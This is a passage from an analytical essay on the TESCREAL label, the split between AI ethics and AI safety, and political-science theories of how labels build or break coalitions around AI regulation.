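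The link to effective altruism is less obvious because its Oxford founders, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, first focused on global poverty. Gleiberman separately supports the link in a critical paper on the movement. She describes its founders as members of an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and three other transhumanists.

Gebru and Torres then trace the funding. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. He was also an early backer of the AI company DeepMind, as were Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, added $30 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, most of what it raised in its first year.

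These payments are good evidence that people linked to the bundle funded the early laboratories, but weaker evidence about who funds laboratories now. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times the Open Philanthropy grant, and Torres accepts that Microsoft wants profits. Some of the links are also less direct than they appear. Globaia lists Musk's company xAI as the recipient of $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy, but according to the note underneath, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

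The part of the TESCREAL argument about eugenics has caused the most offense. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who had children. California forcibly sterilized people in the name of eugenics from 1909 to 1979. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres argue that a second wave of eugenics, which treated enhancement as a personal choice, formed around new genetic technologies in the late twentieth century, and that transhumanism belongs to it.

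They also have more recent evidence. In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist message to the Extropians' mailing list, and he apologized in 2023 after Torres found it. He has also written that humanity might decline if less intelligent people had more children. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring scheme that deducted points from people with an IQ of 100.

Texts like these are better evidence about the movements than the movements' origins are. Galton also developed statistical correlation, but using it doesn't make a modern economist a eugenicist. To show that eugenics still shapes AI, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that it influences what the laboratories build, which is harder to find in mailing lists.

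Finally, they argue that the movements share the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with general abilities at or above the human level. According to Torres, all of them see advanced technology as the way to a future of abundance, immortality and trillions of people living in space. Accelerationists expect AGI to deliver that future, and doomers fear that it will kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

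A simpler explanation is that companies pursue AGI for profit. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* stresses this commercial motive and cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by its capacity to earn $100 billion in profits. Torres says the profit motive is only part of the explanation. But Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did not grow out of these movements, have both declared AGI or something beyond it to be their aim. The TESCREAL bundle may explain why DeepMind and OpenAI started when they did, but it is not needed to explain why so many other companies followed.

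The paper's practical conclusion does not depend on this history. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can show that a system meant to do anything is safe, because it has no defined job to test it against, and that developers should go back to building tools with a clear purpose. Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, centers on the claim about undefined uses. An engineer could dispute that claim, since government institutes now test general models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without listing every possible use.

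### Objections from the left and from effective altruists

Some of the acronym's critics are on the left. James Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which supports both social equality and human enhancement. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, called the attack on TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory. They argued that it lumps together incompatible philosophies. An Extropian who trusts free markets and a socialist who wants the state to extend everyone's life are both transhumanists, but they want different societies. Hughes and Sennesh made the same case in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where the discussion also covered what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

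"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for Gebru and Torres's account, which describes public friendships, public grants and published books. Even some effective altruists concede that the overlaps are obvious. Torres answers the charge of inconsistency by comparing the ideologies to suburbs that have sprawled into one another, with no clear borders and many of the same residents. That comparison leaves room for disagreement among the people it groups together, but the objection about socialists still matters for coalitions, since the label could put off left-wing futurists who would otherwise support strict rules for AI companies.

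Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, concedes more. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several premises despite agreeing about almost nothing else. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections and free speech. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that two groups can share basic premises and still differ too much for a lobbyist to treat them as one.

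Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Defenders of the paper answer that its target is the people who set the goals and provide the funding. Globaia says that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies.

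Torres uses "TESCREAList" in two ways in the Truthdig essay. Early on, it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later, it means anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, with Altman and Musk among the examples. Applying the first definition would require evidence of what a person believes, and few people would meet it. The second covers a great many people, including some who went to a few meetings. Much of the argument over whether the label is fair is about which definition is in use.

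Torres also argues that longtermism is dangerous. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10^58 digital people, and if each of them counts as much as a living person, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. Brennan replies that philosophers in the movement mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to be solved, and that its big funders divide their money between present and future people. Brennan adds that nearly everyone who works on AI safety does so because they expect very powerful AI within decades, not because of a one-in-a-billion chance.

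That reply is persuasive about most of the safety camp, but Torres can point to Yudkowsky as an exception. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2023 how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to repopulate the Earth, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars.

People also use the term as an accusation. The Washington Spectator's *Understanding TESCREAL*, an early article on the subject, described movements "taking on a cultish zeal". Neşe Devenot, a scholar of psychedelic drugs, has applied the term to financial elites who promote psychedelics as medicine, a cause that has little to do with AGI. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies machine intelligence, calls the account highly polemical and says it leaves out other strands in AI's history. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

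Others use "TESCREAL" more carefully. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in 2024, said he shared its inventors' critical purpose, but he also used the word to explain to outsiders why doomers and accelerationists were fighting over OpenAI. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. He risked nothing by doing so, because he was not looking for allies in the ethics camp.

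According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, who belongs to the safety camp, also wants AI development shut down, yet Torres has spent years warning the public about him. A campaign for a moratorium would probably have been small anyway, but this is a clear example of a label dividing people who want much the same policy.

### How to tell whether a bundle is real

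A survey could test the claim about beliefs. Researchers would ask a few thousand people who build AI, fund it or lobby over it what they think of each of the seven ideologies, without using the acronym. If the ideologies form a belief system in the political scientist Philip Converse's sense, a person's answer on one should help predict their answers on the others. Researchers would also need a comparison group, perhaps biotechnology investors, because optimism about technology might explain the whole pattern. Neither side in the dispute has relied on such a survey.

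A second test is whether membership in TESCREAL predicts what people do when something is at stake. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, calls it a movement, and if it is one, membership should predict this. Events in Washington fit that view poorly. Officials allied with the accelerationists spent 2025 and 2026 attacking Anthropic, and the defense secretary used "effective altruism" as an insult. Torres could answer that sects of one religion often hate each other, which is true, but a senator counting votes has to treat hostile groups as separate factions.

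The TESCREAL bundle could still be useful to historians even if the only evidence for it comes from founders and early funders. But it seems to be a worse way to predict who will support a bill than asking people whether they want AI regulated.

### The pause letter and the reply

The ethics and safety camps were already at odds before the term TESCREAL appeared. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed ways to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The quarrel became public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

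The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper had compared large language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them, and warned of the models' biases and environmental impact. Google had pushed Gebru out in a dispute over the paper. The letter used it to support a claim the four authors had never made, that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

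They published a reply within days. It criticized the letter for "fearmongering" and hype about powerful digital minds and traced this to longtermism, which they called dangerous. They argued that the harms of AI come from what companies do now, and listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that pollutes public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to require transparency and hold companies accountable. They also rejected the assumption, built into the demand for a pause, that society could choose only how fast to go.

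The two texts had more in common than their tone suggests. The letter also called for a capable regulator, outside audits, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The reply agreed with several of these recommendations, including watermarks. It objected mainly to the letter's framing, arguing that asking whether nonhuman minds might replace us advertised the products the letter wanted to restrain.

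Some on the safety side gave their critics reason for suspicion. When asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Musk, one of the best-known signatories, founded xAI three months after he signed.

No laboratory paused, but the quarrel was not to blame. The companies had billions of dollars at stake, and Congress had no bill before it for a united movement to support. The quarrel probably did draw attention away from the rules that both sides wanted, because reporters could cover the fight among AI's critics instead.

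### The ethics side's case in 2025

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin and Zurich, has since restated the ethics camp's case without using the acronym. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to three habits of thought among longtermists and effective altruists.

Critics object to treating AGI as certain to arrive, because this determinism limits citizens to discussing how to align it, never whether to build it. They also object to false precision, since expert surveys about human-level AI collect opinions rather than measured probabilities, and multiplying those opinions by trillions of future people doesn't make them more reliable. Finally, they argue that the calculation looks neutral but counts only lives saved, which excludes arguments based on dignity or rights from the start.

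They illustrate the problem with a chain of causes. Human rights violations could erode democracy, a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with others, and that failure could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse as plausible as misaligned AI, and say longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that confirming this would need empirical research.

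Loi and colleagues conclude that genuine dialogue is impossible while such frameworks dominate, because one side's method is designed to override the other's concerns. This is the strongest recent argument against an alliance, but it depends on the safety camp reasoning as they describe. Their example gives extinction a 1% chance and relies on counting future generations. Someone who puts the chance at 20% within a few decades can make the same case by counting only the eight billion people alive now. Loi and colleagues could object that the 20% is guesswork, which it is, but then the disagreement is over a forecast, and people can work together without settling it. A set of experiments published in 2025 found no support for the related worry that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

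Their claims about influence are better supported. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 its fellowship program placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the safety camp had access, but not that Heinrich would have acted differently without it. A camp with less money may reasonably fear being the junior partner in any coalition.

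### How many camps?

Bristow and colleagues think that the two-camp picture is false and that repeating it may help make it true. They reject the stereotypes that the ethics camp blames society and dismisses AI as hype, while the safety camp, which they call "Alignment", sees a technical problem and believes the hype. They grant that some differences are real, above all over how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that one camp leans toward the greatest good of the greatest number and the other toward people who are worst off.

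The split between AI ethics and AI safety does not match how people divide on many other questions. People in either camp may disagree about whether releasing models openly is dangerous, or whether a race really compels developers to act as they do. Both the left and the right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who don't. The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are also misleading, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition would call that a safety issue.

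Their suggestion for dealing with TESCREAL uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a broad concept, such as justice, and particular conceptions of it. The critics have attacked one conception of AI safety, in which AGI is humanity's destiny. Others could reject that conception and still work on making AI safe. Loi and colleagues do something similar when they accept that future people matter but reject the arithmetic.

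Bristow and colleagues rely on examples and published arguments, so they can show that the stereotypes have exceptions but not how many. They believe that most people in the field would support working together, but they have no survey to back this up. They withheld some references to protect individuals and thanked none of their many advisers by name because the subject was so sensitive, which suggests that the division does real social harm.

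### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. From 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set, linking any two who had written a paper together.

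In this network, 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. About half would have if the researchers classed as purely safety or purely ethics had chosen partners at random. Two-thirds to three-quarters of each side's links were to its own members. This is good evidence that the two kinds of research are mostly done by different teams.

The gap looks less dramatic given that 51% of authors in the same study's network had a mixed record, with both safety and ethics terms in their papers. The 83.1% also depends on how Roytburg and Miller sorted people. By their definition, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never share a paper, because that paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have sorted authors more loosely to count links across the divide, and a different rule could give a different percentage.

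They also measured how easily one researcher can reach another through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. This may simply be because safety researchers work in larger, better-connected groups.

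Roytburg and Miller stress that the connection between the camps is fragile, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1% of authors. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered the figure only to 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from some authors having far more collaborators than others, and only a little comes from the divide.

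None of this evidence measures the effect of the TESCREAL label. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of data for their measures of separation, so their results don't show whether the gap grew after the acronym appeared in 2023. The researchers they studied publish at conferences, and few of them draft legislation. People who never do research together can still sign the same petition.

### Who signed the open letters

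Petitions are a rough measure of how wide an alliance is, since signing one requires little of the signer. Of the three statements that drew the most notice, the Future of Life Institute organized the first and last, and the Center for AI Safety organized the second.

| Statement | Demand | Some prominent signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Gary Marcus, Andrew Yang |
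| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Representative Ted Lieu |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry |

The heads of AI companies signed the earlier statement, which made no specific demands of them. Altman and Amodei did not sign the 2025 statement, which called for a ban, and neither did Musk. Its signatories included people with no previous connection to AI safety, such as Bannon, who had been Trump's chief strategist, and Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. TESCREAL, a label about transhumanists and space colonies, doesn't seem to apply to either of them, and "doomer", which suggests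 an online subculture, doesn't fit them much better.

The organizers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence did not visibly win over the ethics camp. The safety camp found it easier to recruit a Republican populist than the best-known critics of biased AI, and none of the four researchers who wrote the reply to the pause letter was among the signatories who drew attention. The TESCREAL label may be part of the reason, but the four had objected to talk of superintelligence before the acronym became known, so they were unlikely to support a statement about it anyway.

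Narrower requests have done better at attracting collaboration. Bristow and colleagues cite open letters as examples of wide collaboration. One asked the European Union to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, another called for restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and a third sought legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. All three concerned technology already in use, so people could sign without first agreeing about the risk of extinction.

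## Theories of how a label could build or break a coalition

People could sign those narrower letters without accepting anyone's wider view of the future. Politicians can seldom take a single position in isolation, because listeners assume that a person who holds one opinion also holds several others. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) gave the classic explanation of how opinions become linked.

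### Which beliefs go together

Converse called a set of beliefs a system if "constraint" connects them. Constraint is how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. In the America of his day, someone who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint also has a dynamic form, in which a person who changes one opinion feels obliged to adjust others.

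Logic explains very little about which political beliefs go together. It rules out wanting higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit all at once, but not much else. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers, who had also withdrawn from the world, to shun machinery, but the Shakers prized it and had built an early washing machine. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed to belong naturally with small-town Republicans, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. Converse argued that a tiny number of people put such combinations together and everyone else receives them as packages. Far fewer people learn why the beliefs are connected than learn that they are. He expected a large majority of Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection.

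People can easily learn from movement labels which issues belong together. A senator who hears concerns about engineered viruses and biased software both called "woke AI" may dismiss both, while one who hears both called "AI safety" may support both. Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL is unusually explicit about its grouping because its letters stand for the ideologies it includes.

The political scientist Hans Noel tried to identify who combines separate political opinions into packages. For *The Coalition Merchants* (2012), he recorded the positions that opinion writers took at twenty-year intervals in publications such as *Harper's* and *Human Events*. He then used factor analysis, which shows whether a few underlying dimensions can explain many separate opinions. Econlib (2011) compared this method to Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal's analysis of votes in Congress. Noel concluded that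 writers had joined support for civil rights to economic liberalism by about 1950, well before the parties in Congress lined up the same way. Bengtsson (2021) notes that Noel drew heavily on Converse, especially the idea that intellectuals organize coalitions and persuade people to join them.

If Noel is right, quarrels among essayists and forum users could matter a good deal for party politics, though perhaps not for a decade or two. Most of the labels in AI politics are only a few years old. But Noel's measurements are twenty years apart, so they give only a rough idea of timing. Even if writers changed before politicians did, they may not have caused the change, since the civil rights movement put pressure on both.

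The public tends not to adopt packages of beliefs whole. When Converse classified a national sample from 1956 by how people talked about parties and candidates, only 2.5% relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9% mentioned one but didn't rely on it much. The largest category, 42%, thought about which groups a party would help or hurt. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for workers, but he wanted private business to run electric power and housing. Many more Americans have attended college since then, so the percentages are surely out of date. If the ranking still holds, "tech bros" should catch on with far more voters than "longtermist" or "TESCREAL", because it names a group that people think they recognize.

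### The cost of agreeing with the wrong people

Coppock and Green (2022) found a gap in this account. Politicians' and activists' opinions fit together at any given moment, but among those they sampled, changing one opinion did not change the others. Their experiment suggests that the opinions may fit together because elites are more likely than other people to be scolded for inconsistency. A senator might then keep to a whole package of positions without believing that they belong together, because colleagues and activists would notice if one were missing.

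Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, offers one explanation of how labels could affect coalitions. *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020) summarizes the theory. People sort the world into groups, identify with some of them, compare those with the rest and want their own to come out ahead. They also see outsiders as more alike than they are. Somebody who uses a label does the sorting for the audience, and once listeners think of "doomers" as a group, they easily lose sight of how much its supposed members disagree.

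Agreeing with a member of the other group then hurts a person's standing in their own. *Fraternizing with the Enemy* (Koetke, Schumann and Levine, 2021) reports two experiments with 653 participants, in which liberals judged fellow liberals who associated with conservatives to be more conservative themselves, and thought worse of them for it. Co-sponsoring a bill differs from friendship, though, and a legislator can also win credit with some voters for working across party lines. Hawley and Blumenthal have worked together on AI for years without obvious harm to either.

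How much it hurts a politician to side with a labeled group probably depends on whether the label has become attached to a party. Affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other political side as distinct from disagreement over policy, is widespread in America, and a label could draw on it. "Doomer" isn't firmly tied to a party so far. If people came to hear it as another word for Democrat, a Republican who voted with the doomers would find the vote much harder to justify.

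### Whose bill is it?

Legislators vote on many bills they have no time to read. Donald Matthews and James Stimson, who studied the House of Representatives in the 1970s, argued that members facing an unfamiliar bill usually look to colleagues they trust. A label can also help them judge a bill. Converse pointed out that the single word "conservative" could let somebody guess who had probably proposed a bill, who would oppose it, how likely it was to pass and what he would think of it himself if he looked into it.

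This works only if the listener knows what the word means and the people it describes hold a fairly consistent set of beliefs. "Doomer" does badly on the second condition because it covers a wide range of views.

However, a senator who hears that doomers wrote a bill learns that David Sacks or Marc Andreessen will oppose it and that a yes vote may be awkward. The label is therefore a fairly good guide to the coming political fight, which may be what a busy member most wants to know about, though it is a poor guide to the bill's text. A partisan cue, meaning a signal of which party or leader backs a position, works the same way and is usually easier to interpret.

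If a label works as a cue, its influence should be greatest on obscure bills and fade as legislators learn more, because a legislator who relied on it to save time might drop it after a staff briefing. Its influence should last longer if it works through identity, since reading a bill does not ease a legislator's fear of being associated with its supporters.

### The devil shift

People in a long policy dispute may also see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin proposed this in 1987 after studying a land-use conflict around Lake Tahoe, and they named it the devil shift. People remember defeats longer than victories, so the other side seems always to be winning. They also find it hard to think well of both themselves and their opponents.

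In Sabatier's theory of advocacy coalitions, people form a coalition by sharing beliefs about a policy and coordinating their work. The theory includes the devil shift, in which people see their opponents as worse than they are. This would make each coalition more cohesive and bargaining between them harder, because people are reluctant to negotiate with those they see as villains. Hostile labels express this misperception and could spread it to people who have never met an opponent. They can also be a deliberate tactic. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on how a side that is losing in one forum moves the dispute to another, draws in more people and tries to "label opponents as enemies".

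The Tahoe evidence was mixed. Participants wrongly questioned their opponents' motives and reasonableness, but the results on perceived power were inconclusive. When researchers repeated the survey in 1990 and 2004, fewer people showed the devil shift each time. The two sides had negotiated a new plan for the lake in 1987 and had begun to cooperate.

Fischer and colleagues ran a broader test, using interviews about the nine most important Swiss policy decisions of 2001 to 2006. They compared each organization's reputation for influence among its opponents with its reputation among everyone involved. In a fight over pensions, 87% of all participants thought the Radical Democratic Party very influential, compared with 100% of its opponents on the left. The researchers also compared how far apart opponents thought they were with how differently the two sides rated the final outcome. On a scale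 from 0 to 1, the left put its distance from the Radical Democrats at 0.89, but the distance based on the ratings was 0.45.

Opponents overrated their disagreements in seven of the nine decisions, by 21 to 40 points. The exceptions were the decisions on the law on foreigners and on Switzerland's entry into the Schengen area. Opponents exaggerated their disagreements more in disputes over economic and social policy, and more with parties and interest groups than with government agencies. Across the nine decisions, they did not on average overrate each other's power, and in three they underrated it.

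The finding on disagreement may be weaker than it looks. Fischer and colleagues used one question both to sort organizations into opposing coalitions and to measure how distant they felt, so opponents were almost bound to score as distant. Satisfaction with an outcome is also an odd measure of belief, because a doomer and an accelerationist could be equally dissatisfied with a compromise on AI and would then count as agreeing.

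Nilsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse in Swedish disputes over wolves, bears and other large carnivores. They surveyed members of regional committees on which hunters and conservationists sit together. In the north in 2013, 86% of the hunting side named conservationists among the most powerful interests, while none of the conservationists did. Similarly, 89% of the conservationists named hunters, compared with 38% of the hunters themselves. The conservation side had only nine people, but the pattern recurred in the other two regions. It had not changed significantly after four more years of meetings. The survey did not cover malice.

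Nilsson and colleagues also tried defining the two sides by the group people identified with instead of by the views they shared. The shift looked stronger for shared views, but only in 7 of 12 comparisons, too few to conclude that identity matters less. Vogeler and Bandelow (2018) studied Stuttgart 21, a bitterly contested German railway project, in *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions*. They found that radical beliefs about the policy best predicted how badly the two sides misperceived each other.

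American AI politics has several of the features that went with misperception in these studies, including strong views, large sums of money and many places to fight, from statehouses to Congress to the courts. *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* reports two studies of partisans, one on abortion and one on politics in general, in which people exaggerated disagreement more about values central to their own ideology than about values central to their opponents'. If the same is true in AI policy, an accelerationist will underrate how much the safety camp wants cures for diseases, and a doomer will underrate how much an accelerationist wants humanity to survive. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

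### One phrase, several reasons

Sabatier's coalitions need shared beliefs. The political scientist Maarten Hajer described a looser kind in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), a study of arguments over acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands. Members of what he called a discourse coalition share a storyline, a short account of the problem. They may never have met, and they may repeat the storyline for quite different reasons. The storyline's vagueness helps keep them together because each member can fill in the details.

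Most storylines are frames, since they describe a problem, but a label for a common opponent can also unite groups that understand it differently. "Big Tech" is probably the best example in AI politics. Left populists take it to mean monopolists, Bannon's audience takes it to mean censors, and worried parents take it to mean the makers of chatbots that talk to their children, yet all of them can cheer the same speech.

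A coalition united only by a shared opponent should be better at stopping legislation than at passing it. Its members can vote together against a bill the opponent wants without agreeing on an alternative, but to pass a bill of their own they must agree on its text. For example, a moratorium on data centers, an age limit for chatbots and a tax on AI profits would all hurt Big Tech, but few members of a coalition against Big Tech want all three.

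### Baptists and bootleggers

Interests can also hold a coalition together without a shared name or storyline. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) address a longstanding complaint that research on advocacy coalitions has neglected self-interest. They add "material beliefs" to the theory so that it can describe how self-interested people work with people who have broader goals. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, published a similar theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. In his example, both groups want laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, Baptists because they want less drinking and bootleggers because they want less competition.

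Yandle developed this theory after he joined a White House economic council in 1976. He meant to teach regulators some economics, but found that many already knew plenty and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in abolishing expensive rules. He concluded that firms often want regulation because it protects them from rivals, and that such deals work best where a real public concern, like alcohol, gives the rule a respectable purpose. Regulators go along because a simple rule is easy to enforce. The firms and the people who share the public concern don't have to like each other, meet or use the same words.

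Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. He moved the example from Sunday closing laws to national Prohibition in the 1920s. His more important change was to the outcome. Yandle wrote that both groups gain, but Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are duped into providing cover for them. His evidence was the banking reform of 2010, which reformers wanted to use to break up the biggest banks but which, he says, left those banks larger. In AI, he wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He added that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them "to be doomers".

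That addition makes the theory very hard to test. Nearly everyone who works on AI policy is paid by someone, and by this standard a safety researcher's salary proves bad faith whatever the researcher says. The argument also applies to Andreessen. Yandle observed that regulation is relief for some and a burden for others, and the same is true of a lack of regulation. Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in companies that would have to comply with AI rules. In opposing those rules, it is joined by people who sincerely believe that faster AI will save lives, and they fill the role of the Baptists. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen repeated the Prohibition comparison on a podcast his firm sponsored.

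Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called the first version of his theory "perhaps novel but crude". Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the theory leaves out voters, although they are the most likely to act on anger. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review by a former regulator, adds that the moral argument that prevails can vary greatly from one administration to the next. That seems right for AI, where the same company may find "safety" useful under one president and "beating China" under another.

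If the theory is true, labels should matter less than the people who use them think, because interest alone brings the partners together. Calling someone a bootlegger could still damage a coalition, because it gives sincere reformers a reason to distrust a company that supports their bill and gives legislators a reason to distrust both the reformers and the company.

### Counting votes

These effects are all likely to be small in any one vote, so whether they change the outcome depends on how close the vote is. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, where 30 members are friendly to its sponsor, 30 are in the middle and 40 are skeptical. Opponents attach a hostile label to the bill, and it loses three votes in the middle bloc and two in the skeptical one. The bill fails if it would otherwise have had 51 to 55 votes, and still passes if it would have had 56 or more.

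| | Friendly bloc (30) | Middle bloc (30) | Skeptical bloc (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close vote, before the label | 28 | 18 | 6 | 52, passes |
| Close vote, after the label | 28 | 15 | 4 | 47, fails |
| Lopsided vote, before the label | 29 | 28 | 27 | 84, passes |
| Lopsided vote, after the label | 29 | 25 | 25 | 79, passes |

The label moves five people in both cases. In the close vote, the sponsor had one vote to spare, so losing two would have blocked the bill. In the lopsided vote, the sponsor had 33 to spare, so losing five would not have blocked it. If a bill has V votes and needs T, a label that loses it L votes and gains it G blocks the bill only when V is at least T and V − L + G is less than T. The formula includes G because an insult can rally a bill's supporters.

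The number of votes a bill needs matters as much as the number it has. Under the United States Senate's 60-vote rule, a bill with 52 supporters was already failing before anyone labeled it, though opponents might still take credit for killing it.

A lopsided vote can also hide a label's earlier influence. Leaders rarely schedule votes they expect to lose, so a label may have kept a bill off the floor. Members who know how a vote will end can safely join the winning side, so the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to reject a ban on state AI laws doesn't show that all 99 senators cared about the issue.

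### Three hypotheses

Official vote records don't show whether an insult or a donor's phone call changed a legislator's vote, so there are three rival explanations of how labels relate to coalitions. Labels may block coalitions by making some people unwilling to join, or enable them by giving people with different reasons a common name or a common enemy. They may also only accompany outcomes that money, interests and party would have produced anyway. Other records of a legislative fight should look different depending on which explanation is correct.

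| Kind of record | If labels block | If labels enable | If labels only accompany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support drops after the label spreads, with no other new pressure | New backers arrive after a shared name catches on | Positions form first, or the label spreads and support stays put |
| Stated reasons | Members who leave object to the bill's friends more than to its text | Members who join use the same phrase and give different reasons | Members talk about cost, jobs or their party's position |
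| Defections | Members whose voters dislike the named group leave, whoever funds them | Members join whose party and donors would predict a no | Votes follow donations, local industry and party leaders |
| Similar bills | The bill with the hostile label does worse | The bill with the unifying name does better | Bills with the same interests behind them fare alike, whatever people call them |

None of these records can be taken at face value. Politicians choose the reasons they give, and a governor who is worried about losing companies may complain of alarmism instead. The timing of labels can also mislead, because opponents save their insults for bills that might pass. A bill that nobody calls "doomer" may have had no chance, so hostile labels could appear most often on the bills that do best.

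Defections offer better evidence, but money and labels often come from the same people. Andreessen uses the labels, and his firm spends heavily on politics. When a member who has received industry money starts talking about doomers and then votes no, either the money or the label could be the cause. Donors may also pay to spread a label, which makes the label one of the ways their money has an effect. It is then more useful to ask whether the same donors would have got the same result with blander language. A good test would compare members of the same party with similar districts and no industry money, some of whom had heard the label often and others hardly at all, if enough such members could be found.

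Comparing pairs of similar bills comes closest to an experiment on how labels affect coalitions. California's governor vetoed one bill on frontier AI models in 2024 and signed another in 2025, with many of the same people on each side. But the texts differed, and sponsors usually rewrite a failed bill to win over the interests that stopped it. Researchers can test a label's effect on opinion much more cleanly by randomly assigning the wording that people see, though the participants are seldom legislators.

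## Experiments on political labels outside AI

Politicians often assume that an unpopular word can defeat a policy or a candidate. After the 2020 elections, Representative Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat, told her colleagues never to say "socialist" or "socialism" again, because she thought the party had lost good members of Congress over those words. Survey experiments can test such beliefs by randomly assigning respondents different wordings and comparing their answers.

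### Calling a policy socialist

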